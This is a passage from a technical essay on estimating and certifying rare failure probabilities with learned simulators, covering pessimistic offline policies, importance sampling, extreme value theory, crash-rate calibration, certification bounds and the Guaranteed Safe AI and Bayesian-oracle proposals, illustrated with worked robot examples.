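Another approach is to keep the policy close to the recorded behavior, which doesn't require estimating the model's uncertainty. *RAMAC* (2025) combines a CVaR objective with a term that rewards the policy for choosing actions like those in the data. This keeps the agent away from untested actions, but it can't reveal that a recorded action is dangerous if the log contains no failures.

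### When pessimism goes too far

Strong pessimism can produce a policy that does nothing. Suppose a delivery robot incurs a loss of 0.2 if it stays home and a loss of 1 if a trip fails, which happens once in 1,000 trips. Delivering has a mean loss of 0.001 and a CVaR at 0.01 of 0.1, both lower than the loss from staying home. But if the planner has 1,000 recorded trips without a failure and uses the pessimistic limit of 0.003 for the failure probability, the CVaR is 0.3 and the robot stays home. Changing this decision would take at least 1,500 recorded trips without a failure, which the robot can't collect while it stays home.

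A penalty on every move can make failure the option with the lower loss. Suppose the original robot, which loses 1 if it falls, also incurs an uncertainty penalty of 0.02 per move. Completing all 100 moves gives a total penalty of 2, whereas falling immediately gives a loss of about 1. The best policy under the penalized loss is therefore to fall immediately. Designers who notice this problem can avoid it by making the loss for ending an episode early at least as large as the penalty for continuing.

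Experiments give weaker evidence of how often this happens. In tests by Rigter and colleagues, MOPO scored 0 on the HIV task, which may have been due to too much pessimism or to failed training. On the currency task, MOPO had a lower average return than their method (64.7 against 78.8) and a lower return in the worst runs (55.0 against 64.0). Its results varied widely between training runs, but they show that giving up average performance doesn't automatically improve the tail.

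Portfolio choice has a similar problem. A regularizer can stabilize an optimizer by adding a penalty that pulls the solution towards a preferred form. But Kondor and colleagues argue that a regularizer strong enough to stabilize CVaR portfolios would suppress nearly all the information in the data, so the resulting portfolio would mostly reflect the penalty. They suggest that expert opinion might then be the better guide.

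### Testing the chosen policy on new data

Engineers can remove the selection bias by choosing a policy with one set of data and evaluating it once on held-out data. In the 20-route example, they could record another 1,000 trips on the chosen route. The new failure count would average one, the correct value, because these trips weren't used to choose the route. New rollouts in the same model would repeat the model's error.

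The test corrects the bias but has too little data to measure a rare failure. The new log still has a 37% chance of containing no failures, in which case the failure rate could be as high as 0.003. If the engineers split the original log instead of recording new trips, they have only 500 trips per route for the test, and the failure rate could be as high as 0.006 even if none of those trips fails.

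The bias returns if the engineers reject any route that fails during its held-out test and keep trying new ones until one passes. Each route passes with probability 0.37, so they need fewer than three attempts on average. The route they choose has 2,000 recorded trips without a failure, but its true failure rate is still 1 in 1,000 trips.

The held-out data must also cover what the chosen policy does. The careful operator's log doesn't cover a route with a puddle on every trip, and splitting that log doesn't help because both halves can lack the same failure.

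## How can a model's account of rare events be improved?

Engineers can improve a model's account of rare events by adding information that the original log lacks, such as deliberate tests of dangerous situations, crash statistics or known physics. Other techniques only make better use of the existing model or data. Rare-event simulation computes the model's own failure probability with fewer rollouts, and tail-aware training helps the model reproduce the extremes in the data more accurately. Extreme value theory adds no observations and relies on an added assumption about how the tail continues beyond the largest recorded loss.

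### Finding rare failures in the simulator

Even in the correct model, estimating the robot's failure probability to within about 10% takes about 10,000 ordinary rollouts, because only 1% of them end in a fall. Importance sampling needs far fewer. The engineers run an altered simulator in which falls are common, then weight each rollout to correct for the change. Let P(x) be the probability of rollout x in the model and G(x) its probability in the altered simulator. From N altered rollouts, the estimate is

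(1/N) · (sum of P(x)/G(x) over the rollouts that end in failure).

The ratio P(x)/G(x) is the likelihood ratio. On average, one rollout contributes the sum of G(x) · P(x)/G(x) over all possible failures x. G cancels, which leaves the sum of P(x), the model's failure probability. The estimate therefore converges to that probability if the altered simulator can produce every failure the model can.

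Suppose the engineers raise the chance of a fall from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 per move. About 63% of rollouts then end in a fall, with weights between 0.010 and 0.027, and about 70 rollouts are enough for the same 10% precision. But if the model puts the chance of a fall at 1 in 100,000, a tenth of the true value, 70 rollouts give an equally precise estimate of 0.001, which is ten times too low. If the model omits the fall, P(x) is 0 for every trip with a fall, so the estimate is 0 however the engineers alter the simulator. Baik, Byon and Ko (2023), in *Robust Importance Sampling for Stochastic Simulations with Uncertain Parametric Input Model*, likewise note that variance reduction in general saves computation but doesn't address uncertainty about the model's inputs.

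Splitting, which Dupuis and colleagues list among the standard alternatives, breaks a rare event into a sequence of more common ones. The robot that starts 10 steps from a cliff and moves towards it with probability 0.30 at each step has a 43% chance of ever getting one step closer. The engineers can simulate 1,000 walks, record the fraction that get one step closer, start 1,000 new walks from there, and repeat until the walks reach the edge. The product of the ten fractions estimates the failure probability of 0.00021 to within about 12%, whereas 10,000 ordinary walks would contain only about two failures. However, splitting can't reveal an error in the model's step probability. If the true value is 0.33, the true failure probability is four times as high.

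Adaptive stress testing trains a second agent to choose the disturbances in a robot simulation, such as gusts of wind or sensor noise. This agent earns a reward for making the robot fail, and a larger one if the disturbances have a high probability in the model. The method finds a likely path to failure but doesn't estimate the probability of failure. In a learned simulator, the path may depend on an error in the model, so engineers have to check it on the real robot or in a physics simulator they trust.

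Importance sampling can also become unreliable when a rollout depends on many random numbers, and a video world model may use thousands per frame. Each rollout's weight is a product over all of its random numbers, so a few rollouts with very large weights can dominate the average. Bai, Dieker and Lam (2023), in *Curse of Dimensionality in Rare-Event Simulation*, note that most studies consider problems with few dimensions and seldom analyze the effect of adding more.

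### Collecting data where failures happen

Rare-event simulation shows which transitions lead to failure in the model, and engineers can then collect real data on those transitions. For example, the robot discussed earlier falls only at puddles. One move in 100 crosses a puddle and one crossing in 100 ends in a fall, so estimating its risk to within 10% by counting falls takes about a million ordinary moves. The engineers could instead drive it through puddles 10,000 times, which gives about 100 falls, and use 100,000 ordinary moves to measure how often it meets a puddle. Multiplying the two measured rates gives the chance of a fall per move to within about 10.5%, using 110,000 moves in total.

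With more kinds of situation, the calculation becomes

chance of failure per move = sum over situations of (natural frequency) · (failure rate in that situation).

The natural frequencies have to come from ordinary operation. If the engineers pool all 110,000 moves and count the falls, they find about 110, or 1 in 1,000 moves, which is ten times too high. A transition model that includes puddles in its state avoids this mistake because it estimates the risk of a crossing separately. A model whose state omits puddles would learn the inflated rate.

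Engineers can also reduce the data they need by using near misses. Suppose every fall starts with a slip, the robot slips on one move in 1,000, and it fails to recover from one slip in ten. In 100,000 ordinary moves, it slips about 100 times. The engineers can then put it in a harness and make it slip 900 times, which gives about 90 falls. Each fraction is accurate to about 10%, and their product, the estimated rate of falls per move, is accurate to about 14%. Counting falls alone would take about 500,000 moves for the same precision.

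This works only if induced slips resemble natural ones and falls have no other cause. Fault injection, in which engineers deliberately disable a motor or block a sensor, has the same limits. Engineers can use it to measure how often a fault leads to a fall, but they have to get the frequency of the fault from elsewhere, such as the manufacturer's repair records. They also can't inject faults that no one has thought of.

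Engineers must run the tests in the real environment or in a simulator that already models failures correctly. If they inject a slip into a simulator trained without falls, they learn only what the network predicts, and Singh's simulators of that kind missed most real falls.

### Extending the tail beyond the data

Engineers can't always cause failures on purpose, and some losses are larger than any they have recorded. Extreme value theory estimates the probability of such losses from the largest ones in the data. For a wide class of continuous distributions, losses above a high enough threshold u approximately follow a generalized Pareto distribution:

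P(L > u + y, given that L > u) = (1 + κy/b)^(−1/κ).

Here b is the scale and κ is the shape. As κ approaches 0, the formula becomes exp(−y/b), an exponential tail. A positive κ gives a heavier tail that falls off as a power of y.

CVaR follows from the same two parameters. If a fraction ζ of losses exceeds u and alpha is smaller than ζ, the VaR lies above u by

v = (b/κ) · ((ζ/alpha)^κ − 1),

and the CVaR lies above u by (v + b)/(1 − κ). The CVaR is infinite if κ is 1 or more. The next table uses a scale of 1 and assumes that 5% of losses exceed the threshold.

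| Shape κ | Chance of exceeding the threshold by 10 | CVaR at 0.01, above the threshold | CVaR at 0.0001, above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0000023 | 2.6 | 7.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.000049 | 3.1 | 10.7 |
| 0.2 | 0.00021 | 3.6 | 16.7 |
| 0.3 | 0.00049 | 4.4 | 27.4 |

Raising the shape parameter from 0 to 0.2 makes the extreme loss about 90 times more likely but raises the CVaR at an alpha of 0.01 by only about 40%. At an alpha of 0.0001, the same change more than doubles the CVaR.

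Unfortunately, the shape is hard to estimate. With 5,000 recorded losses, 250 lie above the threshold. The standard error of a maximum-likelihood estimate is about (1 + κ)/√250, or 0.076 at a shape of 0.2, so a 95% interval runs from about 0.05 to 0.35. If the scale stays at 1, the chance of exceeding the threshold by 10 then lies anywhere between 0.000015 and 0.00068. (In practice, the fitted scale tends to fall as the fitted shape rises, which narrows this range somewhat.)

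Huang and Lam (2019), in *On the Impacts of Tail Model Uncertainty in Rare-Event Estimation*, studied how a missing tail affects the chance that a sum of independent inputs exceeds a high limit. The courier's lateness is such a sum. If the delays have light tails, a very late day usually consists of many delays that are each somewhat longer than usual, and an ordinary log contains plenty of those. If the delays have power-law tails, a very late day usually contains one enormous delay. Cutting off the tail of the input distribution rules out that delay, which removes nearly all of the probability of a very late day. A courier with heavy-tailed delays is therefore in much the same position as the robot.

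In *Propagation of Input Tail Uncertainty in Rare-Event Estimation*, Huang, Lam and Liu (2024) measured how much data is needed when inputs have light or heavy tails. They estimated a probability of about 1 in 100,000 for a sum of 10 inputs, using only recorded values of individual inputs. With light tails, estimates from 100,000 recorded values were usually within 50% of the true probability. With power-law tails, more than three quarters of the estimates from 100,000 values were too low. For a sum of 100 inputs and a probability of about 1 in 10 million, even 100 million values weren't enough in the heavier-tailed cases, where most estimates were close to 0.

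These figures make sense if one counts sums instead of inputs. A hundred million inputs form only a million separate sums of 100. An event with a probability of 1 in 10 million would occur about 0.1 times on average in that many sums. So when tails are heavy, modelling the parts saves little data compared with waiting for the whole to fail. Ahn, Juneja and colleagues (2025) observe in *Data-Driven Estimation of Tail Probabilities Under Varying Distributional Assumptions* that assumptions about the distribution can reduce the number of samples needed.

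The bootstrap is a standard way to check an estimate. It repeats the calculation on random resamples of the data and uses the spread of the results to form a confidence interval. Huang and Lam found that it worked for normally distributed inputs. For generalized Pareto inputs with a shape parameter of 0.2, intervals meant to contain the true probability 95% of the time contained it only 4% of the time, even with 10 million observations. With 10,000 observations, 97 of 100 intervals had zero width, incorrectly indicating no uncertainty.

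Huang and Lam then fitted a generalized Pareto tail to each resample. The inputs followed a t-distribution with four degrees of freedom, and the true probability was about 6 in 100 million. The table shows how often the 95% intervals from the maximum likelihood fits contained that probability over 30 repetitions.

| Part of the data used to fit the tail | 10,000 observations | 100,000 observations | 1 million observations |
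|---|---|---|---|
| Top 5% | 90% | 27% | 0% |
| Top 1% | 90% | 77% | 80% |
| Top 0.5% | 87% | 90% | 97% |

When the fit used the top 5% of observations, more data made the intervals worse. The t-distribution only approximately follows a generalized Pareto tail at that threshold, so the estimate is biased, and the interval shrinks around it as the data grow. A higher threshold reduces the bias but leaves fewer observations. With 10,000 observations and the top 0.5%, the average interval was about 1,000 times as wide as the true probability. Huang and colleagues found that an estimate of the tail's heaviness could identify when the bootstrap was overconfident, so engineers can use it as a warning to collect more data.

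Extreme value theory can't help with the robot's losses, because they are all 0 or 1 and a log without falls contains only zeros. The engineers could instead apply it to the robot's largest lean on each trip and extrapolate to the angle at which the robot tips over. That estimate would cover falls that develop from leaning, but not a fall caused by a broken leg.

### Training a generator on tail risk

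Ordinary training objectives barely penalize errors in the tail, so another remedy is to change the objective. Cont, Cucuringu and colleagues do this for market scenarios in *Tail-GAN*. A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of a generator, which turns random noise into artificial data, and a discriminator, which normally learns to distinguish artificial from real data. In Tail-GAN, the discriminator instead estimates the VaR and expected shortfall of a set of trading strategies, and training adjusts the generator until its scenarios give the right values.

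This requires a score that is lowest on average when the predicted risk is correct. Squared error is such a score for the mean. No such score exists for expected shortfall (CVaR) alone, but one exists for VaR and expected shortfall together, because once the VaR v is known, expected shortfall is an ordinary mean, the expected value of v + (L − v)+/alpha.

In a test on a simulated market with five assets, the method used 50,000 training scenarios and a tail level of 0.05. Its average relative error in VaR and expected shortfall on new data was 4.6%. Versions trained only on single assets or fixed portfolios did well on their own training strategies but poorly on strategies that trade over time. The generator therefore learned the tail risks that the training strategies depended on, and a new strategy may depend on other risks.

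The test gives good evidence that a model trained with a suitable objective can reproduce a tail that appears in its training data. At a level of 0.05, each strategy had about 2,500 tail outcomes in that data. But if the robot's log contains no falls, this kind of training would push the model towards a fall probability of 0.

More recent generators address other weaknesses. *Generative Adversarial Regression (GAR)* (2026) produces scenarios that depend on current conditions and has an adversary choose the strategies, so the result depends less on a fixed list. It also notes that generators built around a Pareto tail need an accurate estimate of the tail's heaviness, which is hard to obtain. *Learning to Simulate from Heavy-Tailed Distribution via Diffusion Model* shows theoretically that existing diffusion models, which generate data by gradually removing noise, handle tails poorly in both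 training and generation, and proposes a method to address this. *An Extreme Value Perspective on Learning Stress Laws* (2026) gives formal approximation guarantees and reports CVaR experiments that agree with them.

Some of this work, such as *Diachronic Sample Integration* (2026), uses learned generators to estimate VaR and expected shortfall because there are often too few tail observations to estimate them directly. But a generator trained on the same observations is limited by the same scarcity, so it can improve on a direct estimate only if its form or its other training data add correct information about the tail.

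### Matching real crash rates

Crash statistics can supply the frequencies that driving logs lack. Yan, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism*, used them to build NeuralNDE, a learned simulator of traffic at a two-lane roundabout in Ann Arbor, Michigan. The roundabout was a good source of data on dangerous driving because its crash rate is the fourth-highest in Michigan and nearly 200 times the per-mile average the researchers give for human drivers.

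Yan and colleagues' traffic simulator uses a neural network to predict the next actions of all vehicles from their recent movements. The network reproduces normal driving well but produces far too many crashes, because its training data contain few dangerous situations. To correct this, when the predicted movements would cause a conflict, the simulator either accepts them, with a certain probability, or uses a second network to change them to safe ones. This second network is trained in advance on physics and driving rules.

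The researchers calibrate the acceptance probability to real crash statistics. If the uncorrected network would cause 100 crashes per 10,000 km and the real figure is 1.2, accepting 1.2% of them would give roughly the right rate. In NeuralNDE, the acceptance probability also depends on the trajectory, so that the types of crash match as well. If the simulator used its knowledge of driving rules to correct every conflict, it would produce no crashes, which are the events that matter here.

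In about 15,000 hours of simulated traffic, NeuralNDE produced 1.25 crashes per 10,000 km, compared with 1.21 in reality. The researchers had fitted the simulator to the real crash rate, so this agreement mainly shows that the calibration worked. The near-miss results are more informative. Simulated distances between vehicles less than 10 meters apart matched the real ones well, as did the time between one vehicle leaving a spot and another entering it.

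A model calibrated to the overall failure rate can still give the wrong risk for a particular policy. Suppose a model spreads the robot's falls evenly over all moves, even though they happen only at puddles. Its overall rate of 1 in 10,000 moves is correct, but on a trip with ten puddles its estimate of the failure probability is still about 1%, when the true figure is 9.6%. A similar problem could arise when an autonomous car joins the simulated traffic. Yan and colleagues point out that people may drive differently around such a car, so the simulator may need further changes.

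Getting the rate of single moves right also doesn't ensure realistic traffic over a long simulation. *Distributionally Consistent Simulation of Naturalistic Driving Environment for Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (2021) describes an earlier highway simulator built from the recorded frequencies of drivers' actions, and warns that small inaccuracies accumulate as the simulation runs. The simulated cars may then meet dangerous situations too often or too rarely, even if each driver's response to a given situation is nearly right.

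### Using physics and known causes

Engineers can use physics to model a transition that nobody has recorded. Suppose the robot tips over when its lean exceeds 7.44 degrees, an angle that engineers can calculate from its weight distribution and the width of its base. If the lean on each move is normally distributed with mean 0 and a standard deviation of 2 degrees, the chance of a fall is 1 in 10,000. From a log of 5,000 safe moves, engineers can estimate the standard deviation to within about 1%, and therefore the chance of a fall to within about 16%. Counting falls in a log of that length would most likely give an estimate of 0.

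The physics gives the tipping angle, but the model still estimates how often large leans occur from the data and an assumed normal distribution. If the lean actually follows a t-distribution with three degrees of freedom and the same standard deviation, a fall is 38 times as likely as under the normal distribution. So a model that includes the missing transition can still give it the wrong probability.

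Engineers can also combine a physical model with a neural network that learns only that model's errors. *PCARNN-DCBF* (2025), a paper on keeping ground vehicles inside a permitted area, compares modelling methods and notes that such hybrids often extrapolate better than purely data-driven models. The physical model can be imperfect, but it must be trustworthy.

A related approach restricts what a network can learn. *Physics-Constrained Neural ODEs for Learning Traffic Dynamics and Trajectories* (2026) reconstructs each vehicle's path along a road from its entry and exit times and the path of the vehicle in front. The network's design guarantees a physically admissible relation between traffic density and speed, whatever values its parameters take. In simulated traffic, the constrained model reconstructed the paths, while an unconstrained one failed. On real data from a ring road, the relation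 stayed admissible, but differences between drivers limited the accuracy. This is evidence that constraints help when observations are sparse, though the experiments didn't measure rare failures.

Knowledge of causes can correct a model in a similar way. In the warehouse example, an engineer who knows the wiring can add the risk of a power cut to the model, even though testing each safeguard separately can't reveal it. The warehouse's log may not contain any power cuts, but the electricity company has records from thousands of buildings. If the chance based on those records is 1 in 1,000 per night, the estimated fire probability rises from 0.0001 to about 0.0011.

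Structural knowledge has to be correct. If the engineers wrongly believe that a backup generator will always start, they will remove the power cut from the model again. In their survey *Towards Safe World Models*, Wang and colleagues note that a physics simulator may come with explicit assumptions about when it is valid, while a learned one depends on assumptions about its data and how well it generalizes. Explicit assumptions are easier to test. For example, the engineers can switch off the mains to check whether the generator starts.

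## What can a learned simulator certify about a policy's caution?

A learned simulator can help certify a policy, which means putting an upper bound on the policy's failure probability with a stated confidence and assumptions. But the certificate is no more reliable than the bound on the simulator's error. Simulated rollouts can't establish that error bound, so it has to come from real data or other knowledge of the environment. For a single policy, establishing it usually takes about as much real data as testing the policy directly.

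The certificate is a sum of three terms:

true failure probability ≤ simulated estimate + sampling error + model error.

The first two terms come from the rollouts. The third is epsilon, the total variation distance between real and simulated trips, which is at most the sum of the errors at each move.

Suppose the engineers simulate 10 million trips and none fails. The simulated estimate is 0, and by the rule of three the sampling error is about 0.0000003 at 95% confidence. If the model may be wrong by up to 0.001 per move, the third term is 0.1 for a trip of 100 moves. The engineers can therefore certify only that the policy fails on at most about 10% of trips.

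| Bound on model error per move | Certificate from 1,000 clean rollouts | Certificate from 10 million clean rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.103 | 0.1000003 |
| 0.0001 | 0.013 | 0.0100003 |
| 0.00001 | 0.004 | 0.0010003 |
| 0 | 0.003 | 0.0000003 |

Rare-event sampling can produce the right-hand column with fewer rollouts, but it leaves the model error unchanged. If the bound on model error also comes from data, either bound can be wrong. For 95% confidence overall, the engineers can allow each bound a 2.5% chance of being wrong, which raises the sampling term for N clean rollouts from 3.0/N to 3.7/N.

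*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024), a position paper on certifying AI systems, gives a slightly tighter bound for a policy that is provably safe in the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, the policy is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. With ε = 0.001, this guarantee is 0.905 for 100 steps, so the failure probability is at most 0.095 instead of 0.1. For 1,000 steps, the guarantee falls to 0.37.

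The bound on model error is hard to find. Pariente and Indelman can estimate epsilon by sampling because the "true" environment in their setting is itself a slow, accurate model. Engineers of a learned simulator have to sample the real environment instead. For a video model, they can't measure the whole distance between model and environment this way, because almost every recorded frame is unique and the log provides very little evidence about the probability of any particular one. But the certificate only requires a bound on how much the model understates the probability of transitions that lead to failure. For the robot, that involves a single number, the chance of a fall per move.

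Current video world models seem far from accurate enough for a strict certificate. Epsilon is at least as large as the error in the frequency of any one event, and Zhang and colleagues found average errors in failure frequencies that were more than a hundred times the 0.001 needed to certify a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 trips.

### Testing the policy or testing the model

Suppose the engineers build a sturdier robot and want to show with 95% confidence that it falls on at most 1 trip in 1,000. They can do this if it completes 2,995 real trips, or 299,500 moves, without a fall, because 0.999^2995 is just below 0.05.

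Alternatively, they can build a model and show that the chance of a fall is at most 0.00001 per move, which adds up to at most 0.001 over 100 moves. Showing this takes 299,572 moves without a fall. Both methods need almost the same number of moves because they use the same kind of log to support the same conclusion.

A robot that only just meets the limit would pass either test about 5% of the time, so the engineers need a robot much safer than the certificate requires to have a good chance of passing. A robot that falls on 1 trip in 10,000 has a 74% chance of passing the direct test. If the engineers instead planned a longer test of about 4,740 trips and allowed one fall, the same robot would have a 92% chance of passing. They have to choose the number of trips and allowed falls before the test, because extending a failed test until the robot passes would make the stated confidence false.

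The model becomes worthwhile when the engineers reuse it for several policies. Suppose the chance of a fall depends only on whether a move crosses a puddle. The engineers record 410,000 dry moves and 41,000 puddle crossings, all without a fall. With 95% confidence for both bounds together, the chance of a fall is at most 0.000009 on a dry move and 0.00009 on a puddle crossing. They can then certify a limit on the chance of a fall for any route of 100 moves.

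| Puddles on the route | Certified failure probability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0009 |
| 1 | 0.00098 |
| 5 | 0.0013 |
| 10 | 0.0017 |

These tests take 451,000 moves, about one and a half times as many as directly testing one route but fewer than directly testing two. Certifying 20 routes directly, without the model, would take about 12 million moves for 95% confidence that all the certificates are right. Both bounds hold for every route at once, so the engineers can use an optimizer to pick the route with the lowest estimated risk without selection bias weakening the certificate.

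This works only if the two kinds of move capture everything that matters. If the old policy walked through puddles and the new one runs through them, the new policy is outside the tested conditions. Direct tests have the same problem. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that results from an autonomous car's test drives may stop holding if people start driving more aggressively around such cars.

Their example also shows how easily people can read too much into a test. They say a million safe miles would show that the failure rate is probably below one per million miles. At that rate, a car would complete a million miles without a failure 37% of the time, so the confidence is only 63%. At 95% confidence, the same test shows a rate of at most three failures per million miles.

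### Safeguards that fail together

Engineers can get by with much less data if a failure requires several parts to fail at once. Suppose the robot hits a person only if its camera, laser scanner and bumper switch all fail. The engineers test each safeguard 408 times and see no failures. They can then be 95% confident that all three failure rates are at most 1%. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three safeguards fail is at most 0.01³, or one in a million. These tests take 1,224 trials, whereas establishing the same bound by testing the whole system would take about 3 million.

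Dalrymple and colleagues make the same argument for two redundant components, such as object detectors that use different sensors. If each fails at a rate of at most 1/n and the failures are independent, they fail together at a rate of at most 1/n².

As with the warehouse's power cut, a shared cause would invalidate this certificate. If a weak battery disables all three safeguards on 1 occasion in 1,000, the true risk is at least a thousand times the certified figure. The engineers would probably see the problem in their tests, but there is a 29% chance that the battery causes no failure in any of the 1,224 trials. Without the assumption of independence, the three bounds guarantee only that all the safeguards fail together at most 1% of the time.

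To certify a failure probability of one in a million, the engineers also need to show that the probability of a common cause of failure is below one in a million. They can't show that with a few hundred trials. They could give each safeguard its own battery, but would then have to look for other common causes, such as dust that covers both the camera and the scanner.

A learned simulator can fail for the same reasons as the policy it is used to test. In their survey of world-model safety, Wang and colleagues warn that this happens when one system both acts and evaluates, because the two roles share data and internal representations. If the policy and the simulator use the same image-processing network, and that network can't detect glass doors, the policy will walk into real glass doors, but simulated tests won't reveal the problem because the simulator omits the doors too. According to the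 survey, the value of simulated tests depends on whether the simulator is sufficiently independent of the policy and whether the simulated conditions cover those in which the policy will operate.

### Verification with intervals

Engineers can give the verifier an interval for each transition probability instead of a single estimate. The verifier then finds the combination of values within these intervals that makes failure most likely. If every interval contains the true probability, the result is an upper bound on the true failure probability. For the robot, the verifier uses the interval's upper limit as the chance of a fall on every move.

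Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger (2019), in *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games*, use intervals of this kind for systems whose transition probabilities are unknown. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", meaning the answer is within a chosen error with a chosen confidence.) Their algorithm repeatedly samples paths through the system, counts the transitions and updates an upper and a lower bound on the chance of reaching a target state. It stops when the bounds are close enough. One earlier method with the same type of guarantee could take longer than the age of the universe, even on a chain of 12 states. The new algorithm often gives reasonably precise results within minutes.

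The algorithm also covers systems that run forever, which are harder to handle. Suppose a robot can move back and forth between two rooms indefinitely. The upper bound on the chance of failure starts at 1 in both rooms, and it would stay there even if failure were impossible, because the calculation derives each room's bound from the other's. The algorithm therefore looks for closed groups of states and lowers their bounds to the bound of the best exit. But a log can't directly show that a group is closed, since there could be an exit that the robot hasn't taken yet.

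Ashok and colleagues solve this by assuming a known lower bound p_min on all positive transition probabilities. After k recorded uses of an action in a state, the chance that a particular possible transition has never been observed is at most (1 − p_min)^k. They consider the assumption fairly mild, since chemists usually know bounds on reaction rates, and a program can read the bound from a model written in PRISM's language.

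The assumption is much stronger for an environment that nobody has described. If the original robot's engineers know of no event rarer than 1 in 1,000, they might set p_min to 0.001. About 3,000 safe moves would then rule out a fall with 95% confidence. But falls have a probability of 1 in 10,000, so a log of that length has a 74% chance of containing none. The engineers can't choose a valid p_min without already knowing roughly how rare the rarest danger is.

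Ashok and colleagues also consider a setting in which the algorithm is given the number of next states each action can have. This would help the robot's engineers because, if every move can lead to two next states and the log shows only one, the algorithm can detect that one is missing. For trips with a fixed number of moves, the engineers don't need p_min, because a clean log of n moves gives an interval from 0 to about 3/n for the chance of any failure they have specified.

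Intervals can be very wide if the model treats every position separately. The sturdier robot's 2,995 clean trips directly certify a failure probability of at most 0.001. An interval model with 100 positions must divide the 5% chance of error among them, so each position gets an upper limit of about 0.0025. The verifier assumes all 100 probabilities are at their upper limits at once, so it can only certify a failure probability of at most 0.22. Certifying 0.001 this way would take about 76 million moves.

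The engineers can avoid this drawback if they know that the chance of a fall per move, though unknown, is the same in all positions. They can then use all 299,500 moves in the log to compute an interval for that chance. Ongoing research on learning uncertain models includes *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes* (2022) and *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (2026).

### A stricter limit inside the model

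Designers who optimize a policy inside the model can account for model error by tightening the limit. If the true failure probability must be at most delta, and real and simulated trips differ by at most epsilon in total variation distance, they require

model's failure probability ≤ delta − epsilon.

With a delta of 0.01 and an epsilon of 0.004, the policy may fail on at most 0.6% of simulated trips. No smaller margin is safe in general, because the real environment could turn exactly 0.4% of trips from successes into failures. If epsilon is larger than delta, no policy qualifies. (An upper bound on CVaR likewise becomes useless once epsilon reaches alpha.)

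A bound on a different measure of error leads to a different margin. Suppose the KL divergence of the true distribution of trips from the model's is at most 0.001. The true failure probability q and the model's p must then satisfy

q · ln(q/p) + (1 − q) · ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ≤ 0.001,

because grouping all trips into failures and successes can't increase the divergence. For a true limit of 0.01, the corresponding limit in the model is about 0.0062. The total variation distance could still be as large as 0.022 under the usual conversion, so a designer who used only that figure would have to reject every policy.

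With a KL bound, the limit inside the model is always above 0, but it becomes tiny as the divergence grows. A divergence of 0.05 already requires a limit of about 0.000025. The bound also has to be correct. If the model omits the fall, the true divergence is infinite, and a designer who estimated it from a clean log would choose a margin that is far too small.

### Pairing simulated trips with real ones

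Engineers can also use a simulator without knowing its error in advance. They run n real trips and repeat each one in the simulator with the same policy and starting conditions. Then they simulate many more trips and estimate the failure probability as

failure rate in all simulated trips + average of (real result − simulated result) over the n pairs,

where each result is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. The second term corrects the simulator's bias, so the estimate is right on average however bad the simulator is, provided that the starting conditions in both sets of trips come from the same distribution.

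A good simulator makes this estimate more precise than one based on the real trips alone. Suppose a policy fails on 30% of real trips, and the simulator gives the right result for 90% of starting conditions, with false failures and false successes equally common. With 200 real trips, the standard error is 3.2 percentage points for an ordinary estimate and about 2.2 points with pairing. The engineers would need about 420 real trips to get the same precision without pairing.

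Pairing helps much less with rare failures. Suppose all 200 paired trips succeed in both reality and the simulator. The correction is then 0, but the engineers have still observed only 200 real trips. By the rule of three, failures that the simulator misses could happen on up to 1.5% of trips. Even if a billion simulated trips show no failures, the engineers can't certify a failure rate below 1.5%. To certify a limit of 1 in 1,000, they again need about 3,000 real trips.

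Zhang and colleagues made similar comparisons with a real humanoid robot, using 50 real trips for each task and policy. Even if every real and simulated trip had succeeded, 50 pairs would not rule out missed failures on about 6% of trips.

### Certifying AI systems against a world model

Dalrymple and colleagues want developers of powerful AI systems to provide quantitative safety guarantees, as the builders of aircraft and nuclear power plants must. In their proposal, a world model describes how the system's actions affect its environment, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks that the system meets the specification in the model. The guarantee can be a proof that the system never violates the specification in the model, or an upper bound on the probability that it does.

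"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks world models from 0 to 5 by how much safety each would provide if it worked. A trained black-box simulator is at level 1. Models whose causal structure human experts have fully checked are at level 3, and models with a proven link to the laws of physics are at level 4. The scale reflects how much anyone can know about a model's errors. An engineer inspecting a causal model might notice that it leaves out falls, but a neural network's weights don't show such an omission.

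The proposal also allows a model to leave some things open instead of predicting them. For example, the model can list several ways a pedestrian might behave without assigning probabilities to them, and the verifier must then check the system against every one. The certificate then doesn't depend on how often pedestrians run into the road, provided that running is on the list.

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) study how such a bound could come from data. They start with a list of theories about the environment and a prior probability for each, and update these probabilities as observations arrive. They want to reject an action if any theory that is still plausible predicts too high a probability of harm, so they need a way to decide which theories count as plausible.

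Their answer uses a fact about Bayesian updating. If the true theory is on the list, then with probability at least 1 − d its posterior probability never falls below d times its prior. Bengio and colleagues sort the theories from most to least probable and keep a theory if its probability is at least a fraction a of the combined probability of itself and all the theories above it. If a is smaller than d times the true theory's prior, then with probability at least 1 − d the set always contains the true theory. When it does, the highest probability of harm that any theory in the set predicts is an upper bound on the true probability of harm.

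For the original robot, suppose three theories have equal priors, and the chance of a fall per move is 0 in the first, 1 in 10,000 in the second and 1 in 1,000 in the third. After 5,000 safe moves, their posterior probabilities are about 0.620, 0.376 and 0.004. With d at 0.05, a must be below 0.0167. If a is 0.016, the method keeps the first two theories and drops the third. The bound is therefore 1 in 10,000 per move, the true value.

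The result is worse if the true theory has a small prior. Suppose its prior is 0.001 and the other two share the rest equally. Then a must be below 0.00005, and after the same 5,000 moves the method still keeps the theory that puts the chance at 1 in 1,000, so the bound is ten times too high. If nobody lists the true theory, its prior is 0 and no value of a gives a guarantee.

Bengio and colleagues tested this method on a simulated gambling machine with ten arms. Each arm had a different average reward, and the machine exploded if a reward exceeded a threshold. The agent had 1,024 theories about the rewards, one of which was true, and used them to decide which arms to avoid. When *a* was small, the agent rejected almost every arm, so it rarely caused an explosion but also earned little. When *a* was near 1, explosions were frequent. For arms with a true harm probability of 0.5, the agent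 usually underestimated the danger when *a* was large.

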